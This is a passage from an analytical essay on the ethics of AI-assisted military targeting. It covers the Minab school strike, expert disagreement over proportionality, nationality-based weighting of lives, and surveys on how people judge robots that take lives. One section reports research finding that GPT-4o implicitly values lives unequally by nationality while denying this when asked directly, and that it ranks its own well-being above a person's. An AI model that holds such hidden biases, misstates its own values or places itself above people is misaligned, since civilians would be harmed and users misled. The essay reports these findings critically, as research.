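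The fullest account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies mainly on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and American records still listed the school as part of the base. Yet satellite pictures showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

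The outdated entry then went into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff to choose and coordinate targets. Work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours, and the school became a recommended target for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target.

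The officials also blamed haste and staff cuts. The government wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, which left one person instead of ten at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the attack. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

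In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to check the target "went beyond negligence". The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, though in May the head of Central Command linked the explosion to an American attack. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been almost finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a later Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the findings until after the elections of 3 November. ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not published them in late November.

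On this evidence, Minab was apparently an error of identification. Nobody seems to have weighed the lives of 120 children against the value of a naval headquarters and gone ahead. If planners believed the building was military, they presumably expected hardly any civilian deaths, so the strike would have passed even a cut-off of zero. The proportionality rule wouldn't have stopped it either. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the rule covers incidental harm from an attack directed at a military objective, and Voss's *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* treats identifying such an objective as a separate decision.

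Lower cut-offs for civilian deaths may save people when an army knows they are there. To protect the pupils in Minab, the army needed current records and someone with time to question those records. The US has made comparable mistakes before. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) cites the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 people, and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten.

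An army that plans in a hurry accepts a higher risk of attacking the wrong sites. Suppose that 1% of the sites on a list of 1,000 are wrongly classified, and that an extra day of checking would catch nine of the ten mistakes. A commander who attacks today hits ten wrong sites instead of one, and so trades civilians' safety for speed without ever stating how many civilian deaths are acceptable. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says that armies currently use AI systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. That focus on quantity makes the trade easy to overlook.

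### The reasonable commander

Courts judge proportionality by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, not by applying a fixed number. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

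Under this test, an honest mistake is excusable only if it is reasonable. Zając would apply the test to the commander's assessment of the military advantage as well as to the final judgment, so a commander who sincerely but unreasonably believes a useless hill is valuable can't use that belief to justify civilian deaths.

The legal test of whether a reasonable commander would consider the expected civilian harm excessive works best if such commanders would mostly agree. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on NATO's 1999 bombing said in 2000 that commanders wouldn't always agree in close cases. It also thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the same attack differently.

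In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) measured how much experts disagree. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) give the details in an earlier report in Hebrew, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*.

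Everyone read about two planned or past attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The descriptions made clear that a less deadly method would not achieve the same result. Participants who considered the target legitimate could say that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, with civilian deaths up to a number they chose, or with almost any number of civilian deaths. The experts mostly chose a number, while the public split fairly evenly among the three answers.

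The table gives the answers of those who named a number. The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half | Air base: median | Air base: middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

Even without the extreme answers, one academic might accept ten times as many deaths as another for the same headquarters. Statman and his colleagues proposed a lenient standard of agreement, under which the middle half of the answers should span no more than the median. No group met it. Academics from outside the US came closest, with a ratio of span to median of 1.15 for the headquarters, while American officers had a ratio of 5.43. Combat experience made no real difference.

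Both groups of experts did understand the principle, since they tended to accept more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as proportionality requires. But irrelevant details influenced the academics' answers. One such detail was a figure of 30 civilian deaths mentioned in the question, which had no detectable effect on the officers' answers.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* emphasises that the Israeli officers surveyed accepted fewer civilian deaths than the American ones. The survey took place years before the Israeli army raised its limits on civilian deaths in October 2023, so officers' peacetime answers may be a poor guide to the rules they will follow in war.

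Statman and colleagues conclude that proportionality gives civilians unreliable protection, even when both sides try to respect it. In the Hebrew report, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman add that courts should convict soldiers of violating proportionality only in rare, extreme cases. They say armies should generally hold back in doubtful cases unless the country's existence is at stake, and they trust proportionality less than the duty to keep harm to the minimum necessary. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, expresses doubt that experts can offer practical guidance and turns to virtue ethics, which focuses on a commander's character.

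Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who responded to the Hebrew report, thinks some of the disagreement comes from different guesses about what the attack would achieve. That seems likely, since destroying a "main headquarters" could do anything from inconveniencing the enemy to ending the war. Real commanders would know more, but they would also be under pressure, and nobody has shown that they would agree more with each other. Kremnitzer suggests asking how many of one's own civilians the enemy could acceptably kill for a similar advantage. Amichai Cohen, another respondent, would judge commanders mainly by whether they gathered intelligence, gave warnings and investigated afterwards. An inspector can check those things without knowing the right number of deaths, and they are also what went wrong in Minab.

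This disagreement complicates training a machine on expert judgment. The officers' median answer for the headquarters was 50 civilian deaths, but a few gave numbers so large that the mean was 11,448. If a programmer used the "average" officer's answer as the machine's limit, the limit would be more than 200 times higher with the mean than with the median.

### A ceiling or a price?

Let *d* be the civilian deaths that planners expect from an attack and *v* the value of the target. A fixed ceiling of *N* deaths allows the attack only if *d* ≤ *N*, whatever the target is. If the limit rises in proportion to the target's value, the rule is *d* ≤ *k* × *v*, where *k* is the number of civilian deaths the army will accept for each unit of military value. The experts couldn't supply *k*, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who calls it a "coefficient", says that nobody can state what it should be.

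A ceiling looks like a constraint because no military gain can override it. With a ceiling of 3, the commander may not order the air strike on the launcher, whether the rockets would kill 6 townspeople or 600. Under a rule that accepts one civilian death for each townsperson saved, the strike goes ahead in both cases. With 600 townspeople in danger, it would go ahead even if it killed 500 people next door.

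But a ceiling is an odd constraint. Deontologists think each person has a claim not to be killed, yet a ceiling of 5 would allow an attack that kills a family of four. It also applies to each attack separately. If the Israeli army had attacked all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, with a separate strike and 15 civilian deaths for each, it would have killed 555,000 civilians, about a quarter of Gaza's population, without exceeding the limit. According to the New York Times, the army also had a daily limit, which allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians in total, but dropped it after two days.

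In the reported figures for Gaza, the number of civilian deaths accepted rises with the value placed on the target. If an army accepts 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior fighter and 100 to kill a commander, it is treating the commander as worth at least five junior fighters. The table of permitted harm in Arkin's governor worked in much the same way. A consequentialist could defend such a scale in principle, but would want *v* to measure the lives an attack is likely to save, and a militant's rank is a crude substitute for that.

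The law forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, so an army needs some way to weigh deaths against the value of the target. An army that relied only on a fixed limit could kill five people to destroy a parked truck. It would be safer to use both rules, so that the limit rises with the value of the target but never exceeds a fixed maximum. A deontologist could still object to all the deaths allowed below that maximum.

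The American cut-off of 2003 only determined who had to approve a strike, so how much it protected civilians depended on whether Rumsfeld ever refused. It didn't cap the number of expected deaths or set a value on each one. An autonomous weapon that has lost radio contact can't refer a strike to anyone, so its programmer has to decide in advance what it does when the estimate is over the cut-off. If it is programmed to hold fire, the cut-off becomes a limit on expected deaths, probably for the first time.

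## Whose lives count, and for how much?

A limit of five civilian deaths applies to any five civilians. But the Pentagon had a higher limit for Syria than for Afghanistan, and a government that lets an air strike kill four foreigners might well refuse to kill four of its own citizens for the same result. Whoever sets a machine's objective has to decide whether every death counts equally, regardless of which side the dead belong to.

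### Agent-neutral and agent-relative value

Something has *agent-neutral* value if it gives everyone the same reason to bring it about, and *agent-relative* value if the reason depends on who is acting. ("Agent" here means anyone who acts, not AI agents in particular.) If two children are drowning, a passing stranger has as much reason to save one as the other. The father of one has a stronger reason to save his own child, but he needn't think his child is worth more. He would expect the other child's mother to save hers.

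Deontological constraints are usually agent-relative too. Drone A and drone B ranked the same two outcomes differently because each was penalised only for its own killings. With partiality, the ranking depends on who dies rather than who kills.

A state can claim a duty to favour its own people because they pay its taxes, obey its laws and sometimes fight for it, largely in return for protection. It can also argue that this serves everyone's interests. If each state looks after its own residents, most people in the world have somebody looking after them, much as most children do better when parents concentrate on their own. This second argument derives an agent-relative duty from agent-neutral value. It is weaker for people whose state has collapsed.

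Both arguments are about helping people, and neither shows that a state may kill foreigners more readily than citizens. A father may buy medicine for his daughter while other children go without, but he may not run over a pedestrian to get her to hospital faster.

### One sum from three standpoints

Suppose the town in the rocket-launcher case is on the attacker's side, and the people next to the launcher are enemy civilians. The attacker counts its own people fully, enemy civilians at one quarter, and the launcher's crew at zero. The enemy counts its own civilians and the crew fully, and the attacker's people at one quarter.

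| Standpoint | A: air strike | B: raid | C: hold fire | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial, leaving out the crew | 4 | 3 | 6 | Raid |
| Attacker | 1 | 2.25 | 6 | Air strike |
| Other side | 7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Hold fire |

From the attacker's standpoint, the weighted loss is 4 × ¼ = 1 for the air strike and ¼ + 2 = 2¼ for the raid, where the ¼ is for the civilian and the 2 is for the soldiers. All three standpoints rest on the same facts and arithmetic, so better intelligence or faster software wouldn't bring them closer together.

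The attacker would prefer the air strike even if it were much less partial. If an enemy civilian has weight *w*, the weighted loss is 4*w* for the air strike and *w* + 2 for the raid, so the air strike is the better choice whenever *w* is below two-thirds. The other side's choice depends mostly on the crew. As long as the crew count fully, giving the attacker's people even slightly less weight makes holding fire the best option. Without the crew, the raid and holding fire would tie at 1.5.

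Favouring one's own side can also be self-defeating. Suppose both armies face a launcher like this one in the other's territory, and both use the attacker's weights. Each orders an air strike, so each side loses four civilians. If both had sent raiders, each side would have lost one civilian and two soldiers. Putting their own people first therefore leaves each side with one more death, not counting the launcher crews. So even a government that cares only about its own citizens has some reason to want a rule that ignores nationality, provided it can trust the enemy to follow it.

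### Soldiers or foreign civilians?

The best-known argument for protecting soldiers ahead of foreign civilians comes from Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, who proposed a code of military ethics for fighting terrorism in 2005. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, set out its order of priorities:

1. the state's own civilians, and others under its effective control
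2. its soldiers
3. civilians outside its control

Kasher and Yadlin regard a soldier as a citizen in uniform, so the state needs a compelling reason to expose the soldier to any danger. They argue that the state isn't responsible for terrorists operating among civilians in an area it doesn't control, and needn't risk soldiers to separate the two groups. Kasher's example is a building with both terrorists and civilians inside. He thinks the commander should attack it from the air, even though fewer civilians would die if soldiers went in. The same reasoning favours the air strike on the launcher.

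A ranking is much more extreme than a discount. An attacker who counts an enemy civilian's life as a quarter of a soldier's will still lose one soldier to save five civilians. A strict ranking puts soldiers first however many foreign civilians are at risk, until the attack becomes disproportionate. Bohrer and Osiel point out that Kasher and Yadlin don't consider whether the answer might change if the extra risk to soldiers were slight.

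The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that the nationality of civilians makes no difference to the risks soldiers must accept for them. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, goes through their example, in which the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah has captured an Israeli kibbutz and the Israeli army has to retake it. The civilians inside might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against Israel, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. Most people would expect the soldiers to take some risks to spare the Israelis. It would be odd if the soldiers could be less careful with American guests, and the guests' politics surely don't matter. But the villagers differ from the protesters only in being Lebanese. Margalit and Walzer conclude that an army must fight as if the civilians on the other side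 were its own, and *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* takes its name from this conclusion.

Kasher and Yadlin objected in The New York Review of Books that their ranking depends on control, not nationality. Because the kibbutz is in Israel, they would have the army protect all four groups. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army doesn't control a place if it has to fight its way in. This seems right. If soldiers must take risks for Lebanese villagers in a kibbutz that Hezbollah holds, it is hard to see why they should be allowed to take fewer for the same villagers in their own village.

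The Israeli political scientist Shlomo Avineri called it preposterous to ask an army to take as much care of enemy civilians as of the people it is defending. Margalit and Walzer replied that they weren't asking for this. A state may send soldiers to rescue its own citizens, as Israel did at Entebbe, without owing foreigners a rescue. But when its own attack puts people in danger, it owes all of them the same precautions. The commander therefore has a special duty to protect the town from the rockets, but that doesn't reduce the precautions owed to the people next door, because the commander's own missile endangers them.

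Luban adds that the dispute is about the minimum care soldiers owe everyone. Soldiers may choose to take heroic risks only for their own people, as long as everyone gets the care that would be minimally acceptable for their own people. This removes much of the intuitive resistance to Margalit and Walzer's view, but it doesn't settle how high the minimum is.

Walzer wants soldiers to accept "some risk". Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, object with good reason that a large army can't work with a phrase every commander would interpret differently. They also ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a neighbour who ignored a warning to leave. This objection is less convincing. Margalit and Walzer had pointed out that some people stay because they are ill, are looking after someone who is, or have nowhere to go.

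Luban offers a more exact measure than "some risk". His *risk-transfer ratio* is the extra risk that a safer tactic for soldiers creates for civilians, divided by the risk it spares the soldiers. If the commander switches from the raid to the air strike, the risk to each person next door rises from 12.5% to 50%, while the risk to each soldier falls from 10% to nothing. The ratio is 37.5 to 10, or 3.75. Measured in expected deaths, it is only 1.5, since the switch adds three civilian deaths and prevents two soldiers' deaths. Luban thinks it is wrong to impose large risks on others to avoid smaller ones oneself, because that treats one's own life as more valuable, so he would reject the air strike on either measure.

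Thomas Hurka's rule that a nation should weigh its soldiers' lives roughly equally with those of enemy civilians also favors the raid, which kills three people from these two groups, while the air strike kills four. But the weights are only roughly equal, and the air strike becomes the better choice if a soldier counts for more than one and a half enemy civilians. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) also describes a version of just war theory that gives more weight to the harm an act directly causes than to the good it does. If the raid were impossible, this version could rule out the air strike, which directly kills four people to save six. The commander should then hold fire if a death the army causes counts more than one and a half times as much as a death it prevents.

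Protecting civilians may not require more soldiers to die. NATO restricted its use of air power in Afghanistan from 2009, and Bohrer and Osiel say that this led to more military casualties. But War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that by 2012 the reforms had cut the civilian deaths caused by the NATO-led force by 69%, while the rate of troop deaths in ground fighting was 7% lower than in 2006. Both could be true, because more ground fighting can kill more soldiers even if each fight is no deadlier. Better training and data can also protect civilians without exposing soldiers, an option the launcher case leaves out.

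All these rules apply in the same way to both sides, but McMahan's view doesn't. He uses "priority of combatants" for the doctrine that a state may, or must, give some priority to protecting its combatants over sparing enemy civilians. He thinks it makes more sense as a claim about what combatants may do to preserve their own lives. For a revisionist like him, what they may do depends on whether their cause is just. A burglar may not shoot a bystander to make the burglary safer, and soldiers in a war of conquest are in much the same position. If the attacker's war is unjust, its soldiers shouldn't be there at all, so they have a very weak claim to shift their danger onto nearby civilians.

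### If the raiders are machines

Most of the case for protecting soldiers disappears if the attacker sends robots. Kasher and Yadlin base their argument on every soldier's right to ask the state what justifies the risk he faces. A robot isn't a citizen or a conscript, and it has no family. Their ranking puts soldiers second, after the state's own civilians, so if there are no soldiers, foreign civilians move up to second.

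Soldiers also have a personal reason to put their own lives first. Luban says people can prefer their own lives to those of strangers without thinking that their own matter more "in God's eyes". But he notes that this reason doesn't apply to a third party, such as an officer at headquarters who writes rules for others to follow. A programmer is in the same position. So even when a machine directs human soldiers, the fact that they would favour themselves doesn't justify programming it to favour them.

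If robots replace the soldiers and the harm to civilians stays the same, the partial attacker's loss from the raid falls from 2.25 to 0.25, while its loss from the air strike stays at 1. The attacker now chooses the raid, as someone adding up all lives equally would, even though it still gives enemy civilians only a quarter weight.

An army may still want to protect its robots because it will need them later. Let *R* be the number of its own people who will die in future because it lost machines in the raid. The partial attacker's loss from the raid is then ¼ + *R*, so it switches back to the air strike if *R* is more than ¾. An impartial adder would switch back only if *R* were more than 3. Luban objects when people count a soldier once as a human being and again as a "military asset", but don't count anyone else twice. A robot is only an asset, so nobody counts it twice, and it is reasonable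 to include the lives it would save. But *R* is a forecast, and officers who hate losing expensive equipment will be tempted to exaggerate it.

### Do enemy soldiers count?

The law of war gives soldiers on both sides the same "license to kill and be killed", in the words of *When you have to shoot, shoot*. The traditional moral view described in Seth Lazar's survey *Just War Theory* matches the law. The legal rule of proportionality counts only harm to civilians, so a programmer who follows only this rule can give the lives of an enemy crew a weight of zero, and the enemy's programmer can do the same for the attacker's soldiers.

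Revisionists think liability depends on responsibility for an unjust threat, so they can't set the weights until they know whose cause is just. This disagreement doesn't show up in the original launcher case, because firing rockets at a town is wrong whatever the war is about. But suppose the crew is about to fire at an army camp, where the rockets would kill six soldiers. The table counts only the deaths of people a revisionist would consider not liable.

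| Who is attacking the launcher? | A: air strike | B: raid | C: hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army defending its country | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| An invading army | 7 | 4 | 0 |

If the army is defending its country, the crew are liable and the six soldiers aren't, so the figures stay the same. If the army is the invader, the crew are defending their country, so their deaths count and the six soldiers' deaths don't. The commander should then hold fire and, preferably, withdraw.

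This seems morally more plausible than treating both crews alike, but it is a poor rule to give to armies. Nearly every government believes, or at least says, that its own war is just. If the side with the just cause may leave enemy soldiers out of the count, both sides will do so, and some governments may treat enemy civilians as responsible too. Revisionists can accept this as a reason for the law to treat soldiers on both sides equally, while still denying that they are morally equal.

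Being liable also doesn't make someone's death good. Suppose the attacker could destroy the launcher now, while its crew of three is beside it, or in ten minutes, when the crew will have gone to eat and the launcher still won't be ready to fire. A machine that gives the crew a weight of zero would rate the two attacks equally. With a weight of even 0.01, it would wait, and the crew's deaths would still almost never outweigh a civilian's. A small positive weight is a sensible default for someone who thinks the crew have lost their right not to be attacked but would still prefer them to live.

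### How much do people favour their own side?

In *Weighing Lives in War*, the American political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino describe a survey experiment that tested Americans' partiality towards their compatriots. Participants read about a fictional US operation in Afghanistan. They were significantly more willing to accept the deaths of foreign civilians than of American ones as a side effect of destroying an important target. They were also less willing to risk American soldiers to spare foreigners than to spare Americans. Participants who viewed the United States more favourably compared with other countries accepted more foreign deaths.

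Participants also accepted Afghan deaths more readily than the deaths of Indians, who were citizens of a neutral state. So people don't simply divide the world into compatriots and foreigners. (Frances Kamm has suggested that soldiers should sometimes give neutral civilians even more weight than their own, which would surprise most of the people in this survey.)

Many of the Americans valued compatriots much more highly even though they recognised that doing so was morally problematic. A machine trained on public opinion would therefore favour compatriots more if it learned from these people's choices than if it learned from what they thought was right.

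Even so, most people don't rank lives as strictly as Kasher and Yadlin do. *Not Just a War Theory* reports that most Americans would risk the deaths of American soldiers to prevent a larger number of foreign civilian deaths, although their answers were heavily biased towards protecting the soldiers. They seem to give foreign civilians' lives less weight rather than give soldiers absolute priority.

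Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023), in *Inconstant Care*, ran survey experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel to find out why people differ in how they weigh their own soldiers' lives against those of foreign civilians. They tested three explanations: self-interest, nationalism, and beliefs about whether soldiers have consented to take risks. Nationalism and beliefs about consent explained the differences between individuals. Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to put their own soldiers ahead of foreign civilians. They were also more nationalistic and less likely to believe that their soldiers had consented.

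The difference over consent makes sense because Israel relies on conscripts, though Dill and colleagues' comparison between countries can't show that conscription itself causes it. A 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books also argued that professional soldiers accept the risk of death as part of the job. If consent matters this much to people, they may care much less about protecting robots.

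Politics matters as well as nationality. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) covers six studies in Israel and the United States, with thousands of participants according to *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026). In most of the studies, participants read about a country that has been attacked and is preparing to strike the enemy's military headquarters in a populated area. They then gave the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable.

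The researchers varied the enemy. Israelis read about the Palestinians, Iran or Egypt, and Americans read about North Korea or Iraq. Some participants read about invented countries, either as citizens of the attacking country or as neutral observers. In every version, people on the right accepted more civilian deaths than people on the left.

The gap remained when participants were observers of a war between two invented countries, which suggests that right-wing participants' loyalty to their own country was not its only cause. Elad-Strenger and colleagues link the gap to how strongly people value fairness and protecting individuals from harm. Changing what participants believed about their political group's opinion didn't change their own answers. Two people can therefore favour their own country equally and still disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable, so a programmer would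 need to set that preference and that limit separately.

*When ideology matters*, an older and much smaller survey by Reifen Tagar, Morgan and colleagues, complicates this a little. The researchers questioned 119 Jewish Israelis just after a war. Among respondents whose positions on the conflict lacked moral conviction, they found little or no difference between left and right over civilian deaths. Both results can hold if the political gap comes mainly from people who see the issue in moral terms.

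The nationality of victims also affects whether Americans want to get involved in a war. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement* describes research in which news about civilian deaths increased support for American involvement only if the victims came from an allied country.

All these results show which way people lean. To find the weight that someone gives to a foreign civilian, a researcher could vary the launcher case. Let *x* be the number of civilians the air strike would kill, and keep the raid at one civilian and two soldiers. Somebody who gives enemy civilians weight *w* should switch from the air strike to the raid when *xw* passes *w* + 2, so

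*w* = 2 / (*x* − 1)

A person who switches at 3 deaths values everyone equally, and one who switches only at 9 counts a foreign civilian as a quarter of a soldier. Real answers would be messier, partly because some people would refuse to add up lives at all.

### Exchange rates between lives in language models

Language models can also favour some nationalities over others, even if nobody intended it. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) inferred models' values from thousands of choices between two outcomes. The model could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out. They then gave every outcome a score, its *utility*, chosen so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the model preferred one outcome to the other.

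To compare lives, they asked about different numbers of people from different countries. For each country they fitted a curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, *a* shows how much the model responds to larger numbers, and *b* shows how highly it rates a single life from that country. Two groups are worth the same to the model if their utilities are equal. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is

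*N*₁ / *N*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁) / *a*)

By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. When asked directly, the model may deny preferring any country's people.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for circular preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and found them less than 1% of the time in the largest models. The models' preferences therefore weren't just noise, but a model can have consistent preferences without valuing an American at a tenth of a Japanese person in any ordinary sense.

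The model couldn't answer "equal", so it had to choose even if it had no strong preference between two groups, and any slight but steady leaning would show up as a preference. The formula can then make a slight leaning look enormous. If the two values of *b* differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is about 1.3 to 1 when *a* is 1. When the model hardly responds to the number of people, so that *a* is only 0.1, the same difference gives a rate of 10 to 1. A rate of 10 to 1 might therefore reflect a strong preference about nationality or a weak response to the number of people.

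The curve is also logarithmic rather than a sum of lives, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. An army that wanted to add up deaths therefore couldn't simply copy the exchange rate into its own calculation. And a model's forced choices between "A" and "B" don't always match its answers to open-ended questions, where the largest models picked the option with the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time.

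Ignoring the result would still be dangerous, because even a much smaller bias could change who dies. As an illustration, the following figures treat the ten-to-one rate as an ordinary weight and leave out the crew. If the town and the raiding soldiers are American and the people next door are Japanese, the weighted loss is 4 for the air strike, 1.2 for the raid and 0.6 for holding fire, so the machine lets the rockets hit the town. If the nationalities are swapped, the losses are 0.4, 2.1 and 6, and the machine orders the air strike.

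Using models from several companies might not solve this. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar values, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same data. They also found that GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, which would be a problem in software that decides how much danger a robot should accept to spare civilians.

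GPT-4o is now an old model, so its exact figures matter less than whether an army checks the system it plans to use. The army could give that system the launcher case with different values of *x*, swap the nationalities, and see whether it still switches from the air strike to the raid at the same number of deaths. This would test the system's advice in the situation that matters and let it answer that two options are equally good.

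## Do people want machines to follow a different morality from soldiers?

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues found in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015) that people seem to expect a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for several others. If so, the public might accept a consequentialist rule in a machine that it wouldn't accept from a soldier. Later studies make this look less certain. In some, people want humans and machines to do the same thing but blame them differently afterwards.

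### A runaway train in a coal mine

The 2015 study consisted of two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a train carrying four miners. Its brakes have failed, and it is about to crash into a wall. Depending on which version a participant read, either a human repairman or an advanced repair robot is at a switch and can send the train down a side track, where it will kill one miner instead.

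The table shows what participants thought once they knew what the repairman or robot had done. The figures come from a follow-up paper, Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*

| | Repairman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Called it wrong to divert the train | 49% | 13% |
| Called it wrong to do nothing | 15% | 30% |
| Average blame for diverting (0–100) | 60 | 40 |
| Average blame for doing nothing (0–100) | 12 | 29 |

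Participants were far more willing to condemn the repairman for killing one miner than for letting four die, and the reverse was true for the robot. But on average they still blamed the robot more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, so they didn't treat it as a machine that should simply add up lives.

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports more evidence of this difference from three further studies. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared the United States with Japan and found that people in both countries put more blame on robots that fail to step in. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes over 80 experiments and concludes more broadly that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

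Scheutz and Malle tested, with 199 new participants, whether it matters to people that a robot uses its victim as a means. It wouldn't matter if people judged robots only by outcomes. In their version the train slows down because it hits the single miner, so the plan depends on hitting him. The difference between how participants judged the human and the robot almost disappeared. Across both, 36% of participants thought it wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it wrong not to. Among those who judged the robot first, 33% condemned it for diverting the train, compared with 13% in 2015. People who accept the doctrine of double effect would expect an increase.

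The comparison is between two separate studies, though, and the new story also put more emphasis on saving lives. Scheutz and Malle admit that some readers of the 2015 story may have thought the miner's body would stop the train in that story too. The order of the questions also mattered. Only 24% of people condemned the robot for diverting the train if they had just judged a human who did the same.

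People also don't always want a robot to save the larger number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments with 3,752 participants, in which people thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. Someone who adds up lives can agree only by counting a culpable person as less than half an innocent one. If they gave each member of the rocket launcher's crew that weight, and the raid was impossible, they would prefer the air strike to holding fire, because the strike is better when a crew member counts for less than two-thirds of an innocent person.

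### Launching or cancelling a strike

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) used a military dilemma in three surveys. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would put a child's life at risk, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Depending on the version, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI decided whether to go ahead with the strike.

Many participants didn't think the machines should be judged morally. Only 72% were comfortable judging the AI this way, and only 51% the drone. Those who were comfortable expected the same of the machines as of the pilot, and more than 80% said that each should launch. But only about two in five of all the people who read about the drone were both willing to judge it and in favour of launching, because about half weren't comfortable judging it.

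Participants judged the human pilot and the machines differently when assigning blame. They blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while the choice made less difference to how they judged the machines. Malle and colleagues think this is because people see a pilot as part of a chain of command and less readily imagine a machine in that position. A pilot who launches is doing what superiors want, which provides a justification, and a pilot who cancels is going against them.

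This is plausible, but Malle and colleagues say only that the difference seems to come from such assumptions. If it does, an army could presumably remove the difference by explaining who gave the drone its orders.

In a later chapter, also called *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) conclude from their research that people want humans and machines to make the same decisions, but judge those decisions differently once they are made. This is because people can imagine what the human went through and find justifications in it, but can't do this for a machine.

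People can also think a drone should launch without wanting it to make that decision. The nine studies in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* found that people dislike machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they think machines can't fully think or feel. They disliked it even when the decision turned out well. *AI in the Sky* asked what a machine should do when it is already the one deciding, so its 80% isn't evidence that people support autonomous weapons.

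### Judging the people who program the machine

Most of these studies treat the robot as if it had decided on its own. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether reminding people that someone programmed the robot changes their judgments. They gave the coal-mine story to 1,002 American adults in four versions. The third and fourth mentioned that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and in the fourth, participants judged the engineers.

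| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The 2015 difference between human and robot is very small in this sample, which is three times as large. Slightly more people thought the robot should divert the train than thought the human should, but chance could easily explain the gap.

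Mentioning the engineers had a clearer effect, even though participants could have worked out for themselves that somebody has to program every robot. Support for diverting the train was 13 percentage points lower for the engineers than for the robot alone, and 8 points lower than for the repairman, though the second difference just missed statistical significance. Chen and Xie describe these judgments as more deontological, and suggest that people may hold programmers to a stricter standard because they have time to think and aren't under pressure. Nearly two-thirds still wanted the engineers to program the robot to sacrifice the one miner.

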